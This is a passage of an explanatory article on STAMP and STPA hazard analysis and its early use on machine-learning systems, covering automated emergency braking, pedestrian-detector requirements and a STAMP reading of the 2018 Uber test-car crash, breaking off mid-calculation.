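# Early applications of STAMP and STPA hazard analysis to machine learning systems

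## How STAMP and STPA work, and where a learned component fits

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when the controls on a system do not keep it inside safe limits. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed it in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Engineers apply it through two main methods. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) identifies hazards during design, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) analyses accidents after they happen. Most of the early examples concern aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants, where any software followed rules that programmers had written. From about 2017, researchers also tried the methods on systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, such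 as pedestrian detectors in cars, a medical risk score and an image generator.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Most older accident models describe an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts under pressure and fragments hit someone. Engineers prevent the accident by breaking the chain with stronger metal, a backup part or a barrier. Leveson thought this approach worked well enough for simple machines but badly for anything that runs on software.

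Her main example is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser that removed heat. The programmers had been told that when a fault occurred, the computer should leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water flow, which therefore stayed low. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve opened and released the contents into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

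*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), the book-length account of STAMP, describes a similar case, the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, as legs of that kind normally did. The software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the program shut down the descent engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Leveson distinguishes reliability, the probability that a part meets its stated requirements, from safety, the absence of unacceptable losses. A chemical plant, for example, can make its product with perfect reliability while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

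Leveson's second complaint about event chains is that the analyst chooses the links. In 1995 an American Airlines jet flew toward mountains near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo. "R" was the symbol for a different beacon, near Bogotá. Those events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations that connect them, from pilot error through the design of the flight computer to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each is logically sufficient, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at pilot error. Event chains also leave out slow change. At Bhopal, where a Union Carbide plant released toxic gas in 1984, years of cost cutting had removed refrigeration, maintenance and staff, and Leveson argues that if one slip had not set off the disaster, another would have.

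STAMP is based on constraints, whereas older models are based on events. It treats safety as an emergent property, which arises from how parts interact and which no part has by itself. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but can't judge whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in. Keeping a plant safe means enforcing constraints on how its parts behave together. Controllers enforce these constraints, and a controller can be a computer, a pilot, a manager or a government agency.

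Every controller works in a loop, issuing control actions to a process and receiving feedback about the result. It contains a process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to pick an action. In software, the process model is usually a set of variables. Engineers call a person's process model a mental model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of slides by Leveson's colleague John Thomas, uses the lander to teach the idea. The unsafe action is the command to disable the thrusters in mid-air. The process model wrongly showed the craft on the ground because the legs vibrated as they deployed, which produced a touchdown signal in the feedback. This explanation does not require any component to have failed.

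### The four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the standard instructions. An analysis starts with the losses that stakeholders want to prevent, such as deaths, injuries, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a damaged reputation. From these losses the analyst derives hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions in the surroundings. This definition limits hazards to things the designers can influence. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing toward the city is not, because nobody at the plant controls the wind. A hazard also may not name a component ("brake failure") or use the word "unsafe", since the list of hazards defines what "unsafe" means. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For example, if the hazard is that two aircraft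 come closer than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must keep that separation.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers with more authority sit higher, control actions point down, and feedback points up. The diagram shows functional relationships rather than physical connections, and it can range from a brake valve to a regulatory agency. An arrow from air traffic control to a pilot means only that air traffic control can send the pilot instructions, not that the pilot will follow them. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a flaw, such as a controller that gets no feedback on what it is supposed to decide.

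Third, the analyst goes through the control actions one by one and asks when each would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas recognise four types of unsafe control action:

1. The controller does not give the action when safety needs it.
2. The controller gives the action in a situation where it leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives an otherwise safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
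4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

They call the list provably complete, though each type has subtypes. Giving too much or too little braking, for example, falls under the second type. An entry needs context to be useful. "The automatic brake gives the brake command" describes an unsafe action only when a context such as "during a normal takeoff" is added. The context must describe the true state of the world rather than the controller's model of it, because the next step covers errors in that model.

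The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how unsafe control actions and hazards could occur. Some scenarios explain why a controller would act unsafely: it broke down, its algorithm was poor, another controller sent it a bad instruction, or its process model was wrong. Others begin with a correct command that has no effect, as when the brakes engage but the wheels slide on a wet runway. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the anti-skid system briefly brings the wheel speed to zero during landing, so the brake controller registers the aircraft as stopped and gives no brake command while the aircraft is still rolling fast.

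STPA produces requirements as the analysis proceeds. The analyst turns each unsafe control action into a constraint on its controller. Each scenario suggests a further requirement or design change, and the analyst records which loss each item traces back to. Writing scenarios depends more on the analyst's imagination than any other step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps, but it did not exist when the early machine learning studies were done.

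### A train door, from loss to requirement

A small railway example with no machine learning shows how the four steps connect. It comes from *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, and does not describe any railway's real system. The report uses an older layout with two main steps, which the following account rearranges into four.

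The losses are injuries to people who fall out of the train, are hit by a closing door, or are trapped inside during an emergency. Three hazards lead to these losses: the doors close on a person in the doorway, the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or people cannot get out in an emergency. The control structure has an automatic door controller that can open the doors, close them, or stop either movement. To operate the doors safely, the controller needs four pieces of information, all derived from the hazards: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency, and whether someone is in the doorway.

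For each combination, Thomas then asks whether it would be hazardous to give the command to open the doors, and whether it would be hazardous to withhold it.

| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Yes, if people can escape to the next car | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Only if the command comes late | Yes |
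| Stopped | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | Only with a person in the doorway |

The first row gives the unsafe control action "the door controller gives the open command while the train is moving", and the requirement follows by inversion: the door controller must not give the open command while the train is moving. Thomas writes the rule formally. For a context c, let HP(c) be true if providing the command in that context causes a hazard, HNP(c) if not providing it does, and R(c) if the specification requires the command. A safe specification then has to satisfy

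HP(c) ⇒ ¬R(c) and HNP(c) ⇒ R(c).

The specification must never require a command in a context where providing it is hazardous, and must always require a command in a context where not providing it is hazardous. If HP(c) and HNP(c) are both true for the same context, no specification can meet both conditions. A program can detect this conflict automatically but cannot resolve it.

The check is only as good as the yes and no entries that people put in. For example, Thomas marks withholding the open command as not hazardous when a train has stopped short of the platform, even if the doors are closing on a passenger. This seems inconsistent with his own first hazard, which covers doors closing on a person wherever the train is. If the entry were changed to "yes", the check would find a conflict, because opening the doors away from a platform is also hazardous. The designers would then need another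 solution, perhaps using the separate command that stops the doors from closing.

The last step is to identify loss scenarios. Suppose the controller commands the doors to close while someone is standing in the doorway. A likely reason is that its process model shows the doorway as clear. The sensor may have failed, its signal may have arrived late or corrupted, or the designers may never have provided a sensor. Each of these causes calls for its own requirement. For example, an engineer might require the controller to treat a missing signal as an occupied doorway.

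### What FMEA counts and STPA does not

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, from the parts upward. The analyst lists the components or process steps, the ways each can fail, and the effect of each failure. In the common industrial version, the analyst also scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores into a risk priority number. A doorway sensor stuck on "clear" might get 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 (invented figures), and the team works through the highest numbers first. This suits parts that wear out. It would not have found the reactor accident, in which no part failed, and it misses harmful combinations because it takes failures one at a time. STPA deliberately has no such score. Thomas argues that a known software error should be fixed, and that any probability given to an unknown one only measures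 ignorance. Leveson and Thomas add that they have seen teams on real projects wrongly dismiss plausible hazards early on as extremely unlikely. They treat STPA as worst-case analysis throughout, so an unsafe action stays on the list even when a safeguard exists. STPA can therefore rank its findings by how bad the loss would be, but not by how often it would happen.

The two authors also claim that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus others, at much lower cost. For details, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. This claim comes from the method's developers and needs support from people with less at stake.

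### Where a learned component sits

Everything so far depends on someone being able to write down what each component should do. The door controller has four yes-or-no conditions, which make 16 contexts, and an engineer can check the program against the requirement in each one. For a learned component, developers choose the training data, an objective and perhaps a target accuracy, and the fitting procedure determines the rest, so no document specifies which arrangements of pixels count as a person.

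Leveson remarked, years before anyone applied her method to machine learning systems, that there can be no failure without a stated or assumed requirement, because any behaviour is then acceptable. Read strictly, this means a detector that overlooks a man in a wheelchair has not failed unless somebody required it to find people in wheelchairs. This is a serious difficulty for FMEA, because listing failure modes requires a distinction between working and failing. STPA has less difficulty at the start, because an analyst can write a constraint on the whole system, such as "The vehicle must not hit a pedestrian", without knowing how the detector works internally.

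Learned components also complicate the search for causes. The handbook gives three ways for a control algorithm to go wrong: the programmers implemented the specification badly, the specification itself was flawed, or the algorithm became inadequate as things changed. The first two presuppose a specification. Thomas's argument against using probabilities also applies less well to learned components, because a known fault in a trained detector can rarely be fixed by correcting a line of code, and a miss rate measured on test images is a real frequency, even if it holds only for conditions like those in the test. It is probably prudent to assume that the component will sometimes be wrong and to ask what the rest of the system does then. How to do this depends on where the component sits in the system.

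When a trained detector sits in the feedback path between a camera and the controller, a missed pedestrian counts as inadequate feedback. The early studies of automated emergency braking examined this arrangement. An engineer can look up an ordinary sensor's range and operating temperature, but can find a detector's limits only by testing, and only for the conditions someone thought to test. The controller also receives the same message, that nobody is there, whether the detector has missed a pedestrian or the road is empty. So the analyst has to ask under what conditions the detector goes wrong, and whether any other feedback would reveal the error to the controller.

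When a risk score advises a doctor, only the doctor issues the control action. In the handbook's terms, control involves authority and a purposeful decision, so the score is a kind of feedback. That label may understate the score's influence if the doctor has to justify every departure from it. The analyst needs to examine the doctor's process model, which includes what she thinks the score measures, how often she thinks it is wrong, and for which patients. Because there is no written rule behind the score, she may be unable to find out why a patient got a particular number, so the analyst also has to look for other parts of the system that could correct a mistaken impression.

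Step four loses one of its main distinctions when the learned component is itself the controller, as with a braking policy trained to turn camera images directly into brake pressure. In a conventional controller, an engineer can read the variables and see whether a late stop came from a wrong picture of the road or a poor braking rule. In the trained policy, both may be spread across the same parameters. Engineers can still set constraints on the output ("must brake within so many seconds when the path is blocked"), and a separate program with written rules could enforce some of them. But "the path is blocked" covers an enormous number of different images, and checking the policy on a sample of them does not establish what it will do with the others. The question of how much testing would be enough did not arise in the train door example, which had only 16 contexts.

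An image generator in a consumer product does not control a physical process, such as a train's braking, so the analyst must first decide what the controlled process is. The product also involves filters on requests and pictures, staff who decide on releases, and users who can do as they like with the pictures. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over, which includes the filters and the release decision but excludes much of what users do. The losses will also differ from those of a railway, and may include a person's humiliation or a damaged reputation. STPA allows for such losses, and researchers later used it to analyse a text-to-image product. But "harmful image" is not enough to define a hazard. Someone must specify which pictures the product must not deliver, which provides a good part of the specification that the generator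 never had.

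## Automated driving and pedestrian detection, 2017 to 2022

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies and found that researchers who tried STPA on systems with learned parts most often chose road vehicles. The car industry had a particular reason to want a new method, because its main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. A camera system can miss a pedestrian against a low sun without any broken part or faulty code, so engineers can follow the standard correctly and never examine the case. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as designed but not well enough, a field engineers call SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".

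### A fully automated car

In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), from the German company Continental and the University of Stuttgart, analysed a fully automated car that Continental was developing. The car was at Level 5, the highest level of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE, so nobody in it would ever have to drive. The team thought that a safe car must be free of hazards both when its parts malfunction and when they work correctly, and they wanted STPA to cover the second case, which ISO 26262 left out.

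The car's sensors, which include cameras, radar and wheel-speed sensors, supply a model of the surroundings. Planning software chooses a manoeuvre and calculates a path. The automated driving platform is the main controller in the control structure. It issues a control action called a trajectory, a timed series of points that gives the car's position, speed, acceleration and path curvature. A motion controller turns the trajectory into commands for the brakes, steering and engine, and the sensors send feedback to the platform.

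The team identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 scenarios. In one unsafe control action, the platform provides no valid trajectory while the car is going too fast on a highway. In one scenario that leads to this, the platform loses communication with the remote servers and is left with wrong signals. The team then derived the constraint that the platform must receive correct data from the servers without delay.

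Abdulkhaleq and colleagues also rated the hazards using ISO 26262, in which engineers grade how severe the harm would be, how often the car will be in the situation, and how well people could control the outcome. Loss of steering on a highway was rated C on a scale from A to D. Every hazardous event received the worst grade for controllability, because a Level 5 car has no driver to take control. Leveson and Thomas keep likelihood out of STPA. The ISO rating brings some of it back, but only the likelihood of being in a situation, such as on a highway, and not the likelihood of a software error. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues found no guidance on which variables belong in an STPA process model, so they took some from the ISO procedure's list of driving situations, such as whether the road is a highway, an intersection or a city street.

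The analysis represents perception as sensors that feed a model of the surroundings. Two of the published hazards concern perception: the car does not detect a moving obstacle ahead, and the car receives wrong data about its environment. Under the later *STPA Handbook*, both would count as causes, and the hazard would be that the car gets too close to something. Mixing causes with hazards probably explains why the team had more than six times as many hazards as unsafe control actions, and it makes the count of 176 hazards hard to compare with other studies.

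The wording of the constraints is a larger problem for a learned detector. One constraint requires the car to receive correct data all the time while driving on a road. An engineer can't test that without knowing how wrong the data may be, for how long, and about which objects.

### One emergency brake

Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) analysed a much smaller system in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*. AEB stands for autonomous emergency braking, and a Level 4 car drives itself without relying on a driver, but only under certain conditions. The team, from the University of Waterloo and two suppliers, QNX and Renesas, had an existing vehicle that needed a safety analysis. They had planned to use the usual ISO 26262 procedure until they learned about STPA. To avoid bias, they analysed a generic brake without looking at the vehicle's implementation,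 then compared the resulting requirements with the real design to look for gaps.

As the car approaches an object, it passes a warning distance and then a distance at which the normal brakes act. If these do not slow it enough, it reaches the collision-imminent distance, where the emergency system takes over to stop the car before it comes within a fixed minimum safe distance of the object. The other distances vary with speed, weather and road surface.

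The team settled on three accidents: the car hits a mobile object, the car hits an immobile object, or passengers are injured without a collision, for example by violent braking. They had first sorted objects into categories such as pedestrians, cyclists and stationary objects. But wind can roll a stationary dustbin into the road, so they instead classed objects by whether they can move at all. Their three published hazards are driving within the minimum safe distance of a mobile object ahead, driving within that distance of a prohibited area, and exposing passengers to excessive forces.

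In the control structure, the emergency braking controller commands the brakes, which act on the vehicle as it moves through its environment. Two sets of sensors, one for the vehicle's own state and one for its surroundings, send feedback to a state estimator that informs the controller. The two control actions are a command for zero brake force and a command for any force up to the maximum. The paper gives sample unsafe control actions but no total. In the most important one, the controller gives no brake command although the car is inside the collision-imminent distance.

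All of perception is therefore in one box. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the brake has access to predictions of where other objects will go, and that all components work correctly. However, when they looked for reasons why the controller might withhold the brake command, they listed a wrongly predicted path and an image processing fault, which are failures in functions they had assumed would work. They were aware of the general difficulty and counted their assumptions as part of the remaining risk.

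Their method of finding causes is also poorly suited to a learned detector. For each of four blocks (sensors, controller, actuator and controlled process), they asked whether information could be missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed. They then paired each possibility with four possible reasons: spoofing, component failure, unmet electrical requirements or failed communication. This produces a table of 64 combinations, which a program could generate, and the team liked it because it saved them from brainstorming. But if a detector misses wheelchair users because its training images showed hardly any of them, none of the four reasons applies. In the published example, the image-processing fault appears in the written rationale that accompanies the table, and someone still had to think of it.

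An analyst can also represent perception by treating a sensor's output as if it were a control action. Hawkins, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, gives an example from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The radar may provide no data, give the wrong speed, send data too late, or stop sending it too soon. This is broader than the handbook's idea of control, since a radar doesn't control anything, but it makes the analyst examine the feedback in detail.

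### Whether STPA finds more

Sharma and colleagues, citing Leveson's book, repeat the claim by STPA's developers that it finds everything other methods find. They did not apply another method to their brake and left a comparison to future work.

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) compares the four methods on one emergency braking system, which detects objects, warns the driver and brakes partly or fully. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), analysts apply prompts such as "no", "more" or "less" to each function to find deviations. In FRAM (functional resonance analysis method), they look for ways that ordinary variation in several functions can combine to cause problems.

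Sun and colleagues took their criteria from the "unified theory of acceptance and use of technology", a model of why people adopt a new tool. Its usual factors are how useful people expect the tool to be, how much effort it takes, what colleagues think of it and what support is available. They used the model to judge how applicable each of the four methods is to autonomous vehicles, and they also discuss each method's advantages and the possibility of combining them. Such a study can help a company choose a method that its engineers will accept, but it does not show that STPA finds more real hazards. Showing that would require checking each method's output against an independent list of hazards or a record of later accidents.

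Hawkins describes a 2018 assessment of automated lane centring by Becker and colleagues for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They applied HAZOP's seven guidewords to 24 functions and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. They then used STPA and found more than 1,000 distinct causal factors. One malfunction, such as steering in the wrong direction, can have dozens of causes, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Hawkins takes the larger count as a sign of how complex STPA is, and considers its last step, the search for scenarios, the most difficult.

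### Turning scenarios into tests

Siddartha Khastgir and colleagues proposed in 2021 that engineers derive test scenarios for automated vehicles from STPA. Test cars rarely encounter dangerous situations on ordinary roads, but an STPA analysis already lists such situations and their possible causes.

An engineer could derive a test from the unsafe control action for the emergency brake. The action's context sets the starting conditions, in which the car is closer to an object than the collision-imminent distance. A loss scenario provides the difficulty, such as a pedestrian whose path the software predicts wrongly. The engineer then adds details that might produce this error, perhaps a person who walks along the kerb, stops, and then turns into the road at dusk. To pass, the system must meet the safety constraint by issuing the brake command in time.

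In the survey, only four of the 31 studies produced test cases. Such tests also cover only scenarios the analyst thought of. If nobody suspects that the detector has trouble with people carrying large umbrellas, the analysis will not produce a test with an umbrella. An engineer can partly make up for this by varying clothing, light and movement at random within each scenario.

### A missed pedestrian, from loss to requirement

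By 2022 some analysts were applying STPA to AI components themselves. Acar Celik and colleagues applied it to a machine-learning perception component in a paper at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference. In a master's thesis at Stuttgart, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*, Zimmermann (2022) looked for a case study with safety-critical AI parts.

The following table uses a missed pedestrian to illustrate the reasoning. The hazard and the unsafe control action come from Sharma and colleagues. The requirement on the brake comes from *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a pedestrian emergency brake with a learned detector. SMIRK's developers did not use STPA, but they treated the missed pedestrian as a hazard to address through requirements on the detector. The remaining entries connect these steps.

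| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury of a pedestrian |
| Hazard | The car comes within the minimum safe distance of a mobile object ahead |
| Unsafe control action | The controller gives no brake command inside the collision-imminent distance |
| False process model | Nobody is on a collision course |
| Loss scenario | The detector reports no person in images that show one |
| Requirement on the brake | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
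| Requirement on the detector | Report pedestrians on the car's path early enough and often enough for the brake to act |

The "if and only if" covers two dangers. Withholding the brake command is hazardous when a person is in the way, and giving it is hazardous when the road is clear, because a car behind may run into the braking car. In Thomas's notation from the train door example, HNP is true in the first context and HP in the second. The two are never true in the same context, so the specification is consistent. But the controller relies only on the detector's output, so the unsafe control action occurs whenever a person is in the way and the output shows a clear road.

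A detector that fails to detect a pedestrian still sends a normal signal, so the train door's remedy for a missing signal does not help here. Engineers can add feedback from a source such as radar that fails under different conditions, slow the car in conditions where the detector is known to be weak, or improve the detector. STPA is useful here because the first two options change the rest of the car, and someone who looked only at the detector's accuracy might never consider them.

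The requirement on the detector still needs numbers, because nobody can reasonably demand that a trained detector never miss a person. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows one way to set them, using a component that recognises stop signs. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept and estimate how many signs the car will meet in that distance. Together these give a permissible probability of missing any one sign. The engineers then work out how many camera frames the decision software needs before it can act, and how far away the sign must be for the car to stop comfortably. In the paper's example, the component must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres.

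The same reasoning works for a pedestrian, here with invented figures. A car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, brakes at 7 metres per second squared, takes half a second to respond and should stop 2 metres short. The distance it needs is

13.9² / (2 × 7) + 13.9 × 0.5 + 2 ≈ 23 metres.

If the camera takes 30 frames per second and the controller needs ten frames before it brakes, the car travels almost 5 more metres while the camera captures them. The detector must therefore start recognising the pedestrian at about 27 metres. A requirement might read: "The detector shall report a pedestrian on the car's path in at least 95% of frames at distances up to 27 metres."

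The requirements must also limit false reports. Hawkins's example allows a false stop sign in less than 1% of frames where there is none. At 30 frames per second, a 1% rate would mean a false report about every three seconds, so a controller could not safely brake on a single frame. Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each report, and engineers choose the score above which a report counts. Lowering this threshold means the detector misses fewer people but reports more who are not there, a trade-off that the train door specification did not involve.

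### Testing the requirement on a trained network

An engineer can test the 95% figure on labelled images, but the result may be a poor measure of safety, because the requirement counts single frames and the danger comes from missing a pedestrian in many frames in a row. Suppose two detectors each find the pedestrian in 95% of frames. The first misses frames at random, whoever is in view, so the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The second finds 19 out of 20 people in every frame and never finds the twentieth, perhaps because that person uses a wheelchair. Both detectors pass the test, but the second would let the car drive into one pedestrian in twenty if nothing else stopped it.

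Real detectors probably lie between these extremes. Successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, so an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem for lane detection in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. They write that, in the worst case, a blind spot or a gap in the data makes the failure certain whenever the triggering input appears. A probabilistic limit does not help with such a failure, so developers have to find and remove it.

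A better requirement would therefore count encounters with people, and limit how often the detector misses someone for so long that the car can't brake in time. Testing this takes far more data, because a thousand frames of one person crossing one road count as one encounter. If a detector misses no one in n independent encounters, the upper limit on its miss rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 encounters, the engineer needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Making the same claim separately for wheelchair users, children, and people at night in the rain takes about 3,000 such encounters for each.

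Road testing alone is impractical for the whole car. Shahbeigi and colleagues set a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for keeping a car in its lane. By the same rule, showing that a car meets this limit would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or some 34,000 years for a single car running continuously.

The detector's test score also depends on whoever decides whether to label a person on a scooter, or one half hidden behind a van, as a pedestrian. An overall miss rate counts every missed pedestrian equally, wherever they are. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that missing someone on the pavement may pose negligible risk, while missing someone in the car's path could be catastrophic.

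The requirement is testable for specified kinds of people under specified conditions, provided that the test images represent both. The rest of the control structure still has to handle pedestrians the detector misses, so there is reason to continue the STPA analysis after writing the detector's requirement.

### A HAZOP for perception

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) address the same problem, starting with the detector. They argue that the decision-making part of an autonomous vehicle has to treat the perception system's "world model" as true because it has nothing else to check it against, so even a correct decision algorithm can produce dangerous behaviour if the model is wrong. They use the term "hazardous internal system state" for a model that differs significantly from the real world. They specify a significant difference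 because any such model lags slightly behind events and has limited resolution.

Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP to study a problem very close to STPA's false process model. They assume that someone has already analysed hazards for the whole vehicle, and they look for causes of those hazards in sensors and learned components by applying a series of guidewords to each function. Hawkins's York guidance lists a set that other researchers had proposed for perception: "no", "non-existent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". For a pedestrian detector, "no" suggests that it misses a person, and "non-existent" suggests that it detects a person who is not there. "Erroneous" might suggest a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist, so that the software predicts the wrong path. "Too large" and "too small" might refer to the box that the detector draws around a person, from which the software may misjudge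 the distance.

Working through a list of HAZOP prompts takes little imagination and identifies false alarms as readily as missed detections. An STPA analyst identifies false alarms only if the losses include harm to the car's occupants or to the driver behind. But HAZOP prompts do not lead the analyst to ask what the brake controller does with a wrong report or whether another sensor could correct it. Those questions have to come from the vehicle-level analysis, which could itself be an STPA.

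Molloy and McDermid also explain why learned components go wrong better than the four reasons in Sharma and colleagues' table do. Drawing on earlier work, they distinguish uncertainty due to model fit, poor input such as a dark or blurred image, and use outside the conditions the model was meant for. An STPA analyst could use these categories directly when looking for loss scenarios. In their experience, STPA has limitations when a driver and an automated system share control, as at Level 2, where the driver must supervise constantly, though they add that analysts can extend STPA models to handle this. They did not try both methods on the same detector, so their study gives no grounds for ranking them.

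### Practice by 2026

Carmakers now have a specification for AI components, ISO/PAS 8800, which Hawkins's stop-sign example illustrates. Engineers still identify vehicle hazards under the older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and pass safety requirements down to the AI component. Developers must trace each refined requirement back to one of these safety requirements, or to an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error. They must also report any part of the input space where the component does not meet its requirements, so that engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle can compensate. In STPA terms, these reports give the designers of the control structure some of the information they need about unreliable feedback.

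Deriving numerical requirements for a neural network from a vehicle hazard remains difficult. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe their 2025 study as the first detailed case study of this process. Their car drives at 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide, and a learned component finds the lane markings. From the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, they derive a perception requirement that the error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. They then derive requirements for the network, including an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995.

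Each number can be traced to its origin, which is a clear advance on "must receive correct data", but some of the derivations are weak. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, the team used a model in which failures grow over time, which gave a required accuracy of 0.973. They then accepted 0.889 after weighing other safeguards in the car and their validation results, which allows about four times as many errors. They also limited the average squared position error to "0.66 m", although squared errors are measured in square metres. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres it is supposed to guarantee.

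To deal with changes in the car's operating conditions, engineers divide these into smaller domains, such as sunny weather and rain, and set performance requirements for each. They add domains until they have covered everything that affects the network. The road surface affects lane detection, for example, but ambient temperature may not. The procedure helps to expose a detector that works well on average but badly in rain, though it relies on experts to recognise which conditions matter.

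Engineers still use STPA in this work, mainly to analyze the vehicle. Hawkins's guidance lists HAZOP and STPA as the two methods engineers most commonly adopt for autonomous driving. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, maps STPA's terms onto those of ISO 21448 and extends the method.

Some perception components still escape close examination. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, gives the example of a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If perception wrongly classes a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. Under ISO 26262, the team rated this function as needing only ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible for the car. A separate assessment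 under ISO 21448 found that the same error could cause severe injury. The team used a cause tree to trace the error to a possible flaw in what the network had learned, and called for a second kind of sensing to confirm that the car is on a suitable road.

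## The 2018 Uber test-car crash as a STAMP accident analysis

Uber's self-driving test cars needed a person at the wheel to catch the software's mistakes, like the hands-free car in Qualcomm's example. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car logged how its software classified her and what it planned to do, so an analyst can use STAMP to work backwards from the accident to its causes, as CAST does. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

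### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second) when its radar first detected Herzberg, who was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
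| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no known direction of travel.

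The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more braking than these limits allowed, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, as it did here 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

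The one-second pause looks like the decisive flaw, but a rough calculation suggests that the earlier predictions mattered more. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, which was longer than the time left when the pause began. Braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed only to the low or mid thirties in miles per hour. To stop completely within the limits, the car needed about

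20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 + 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 42 metres.

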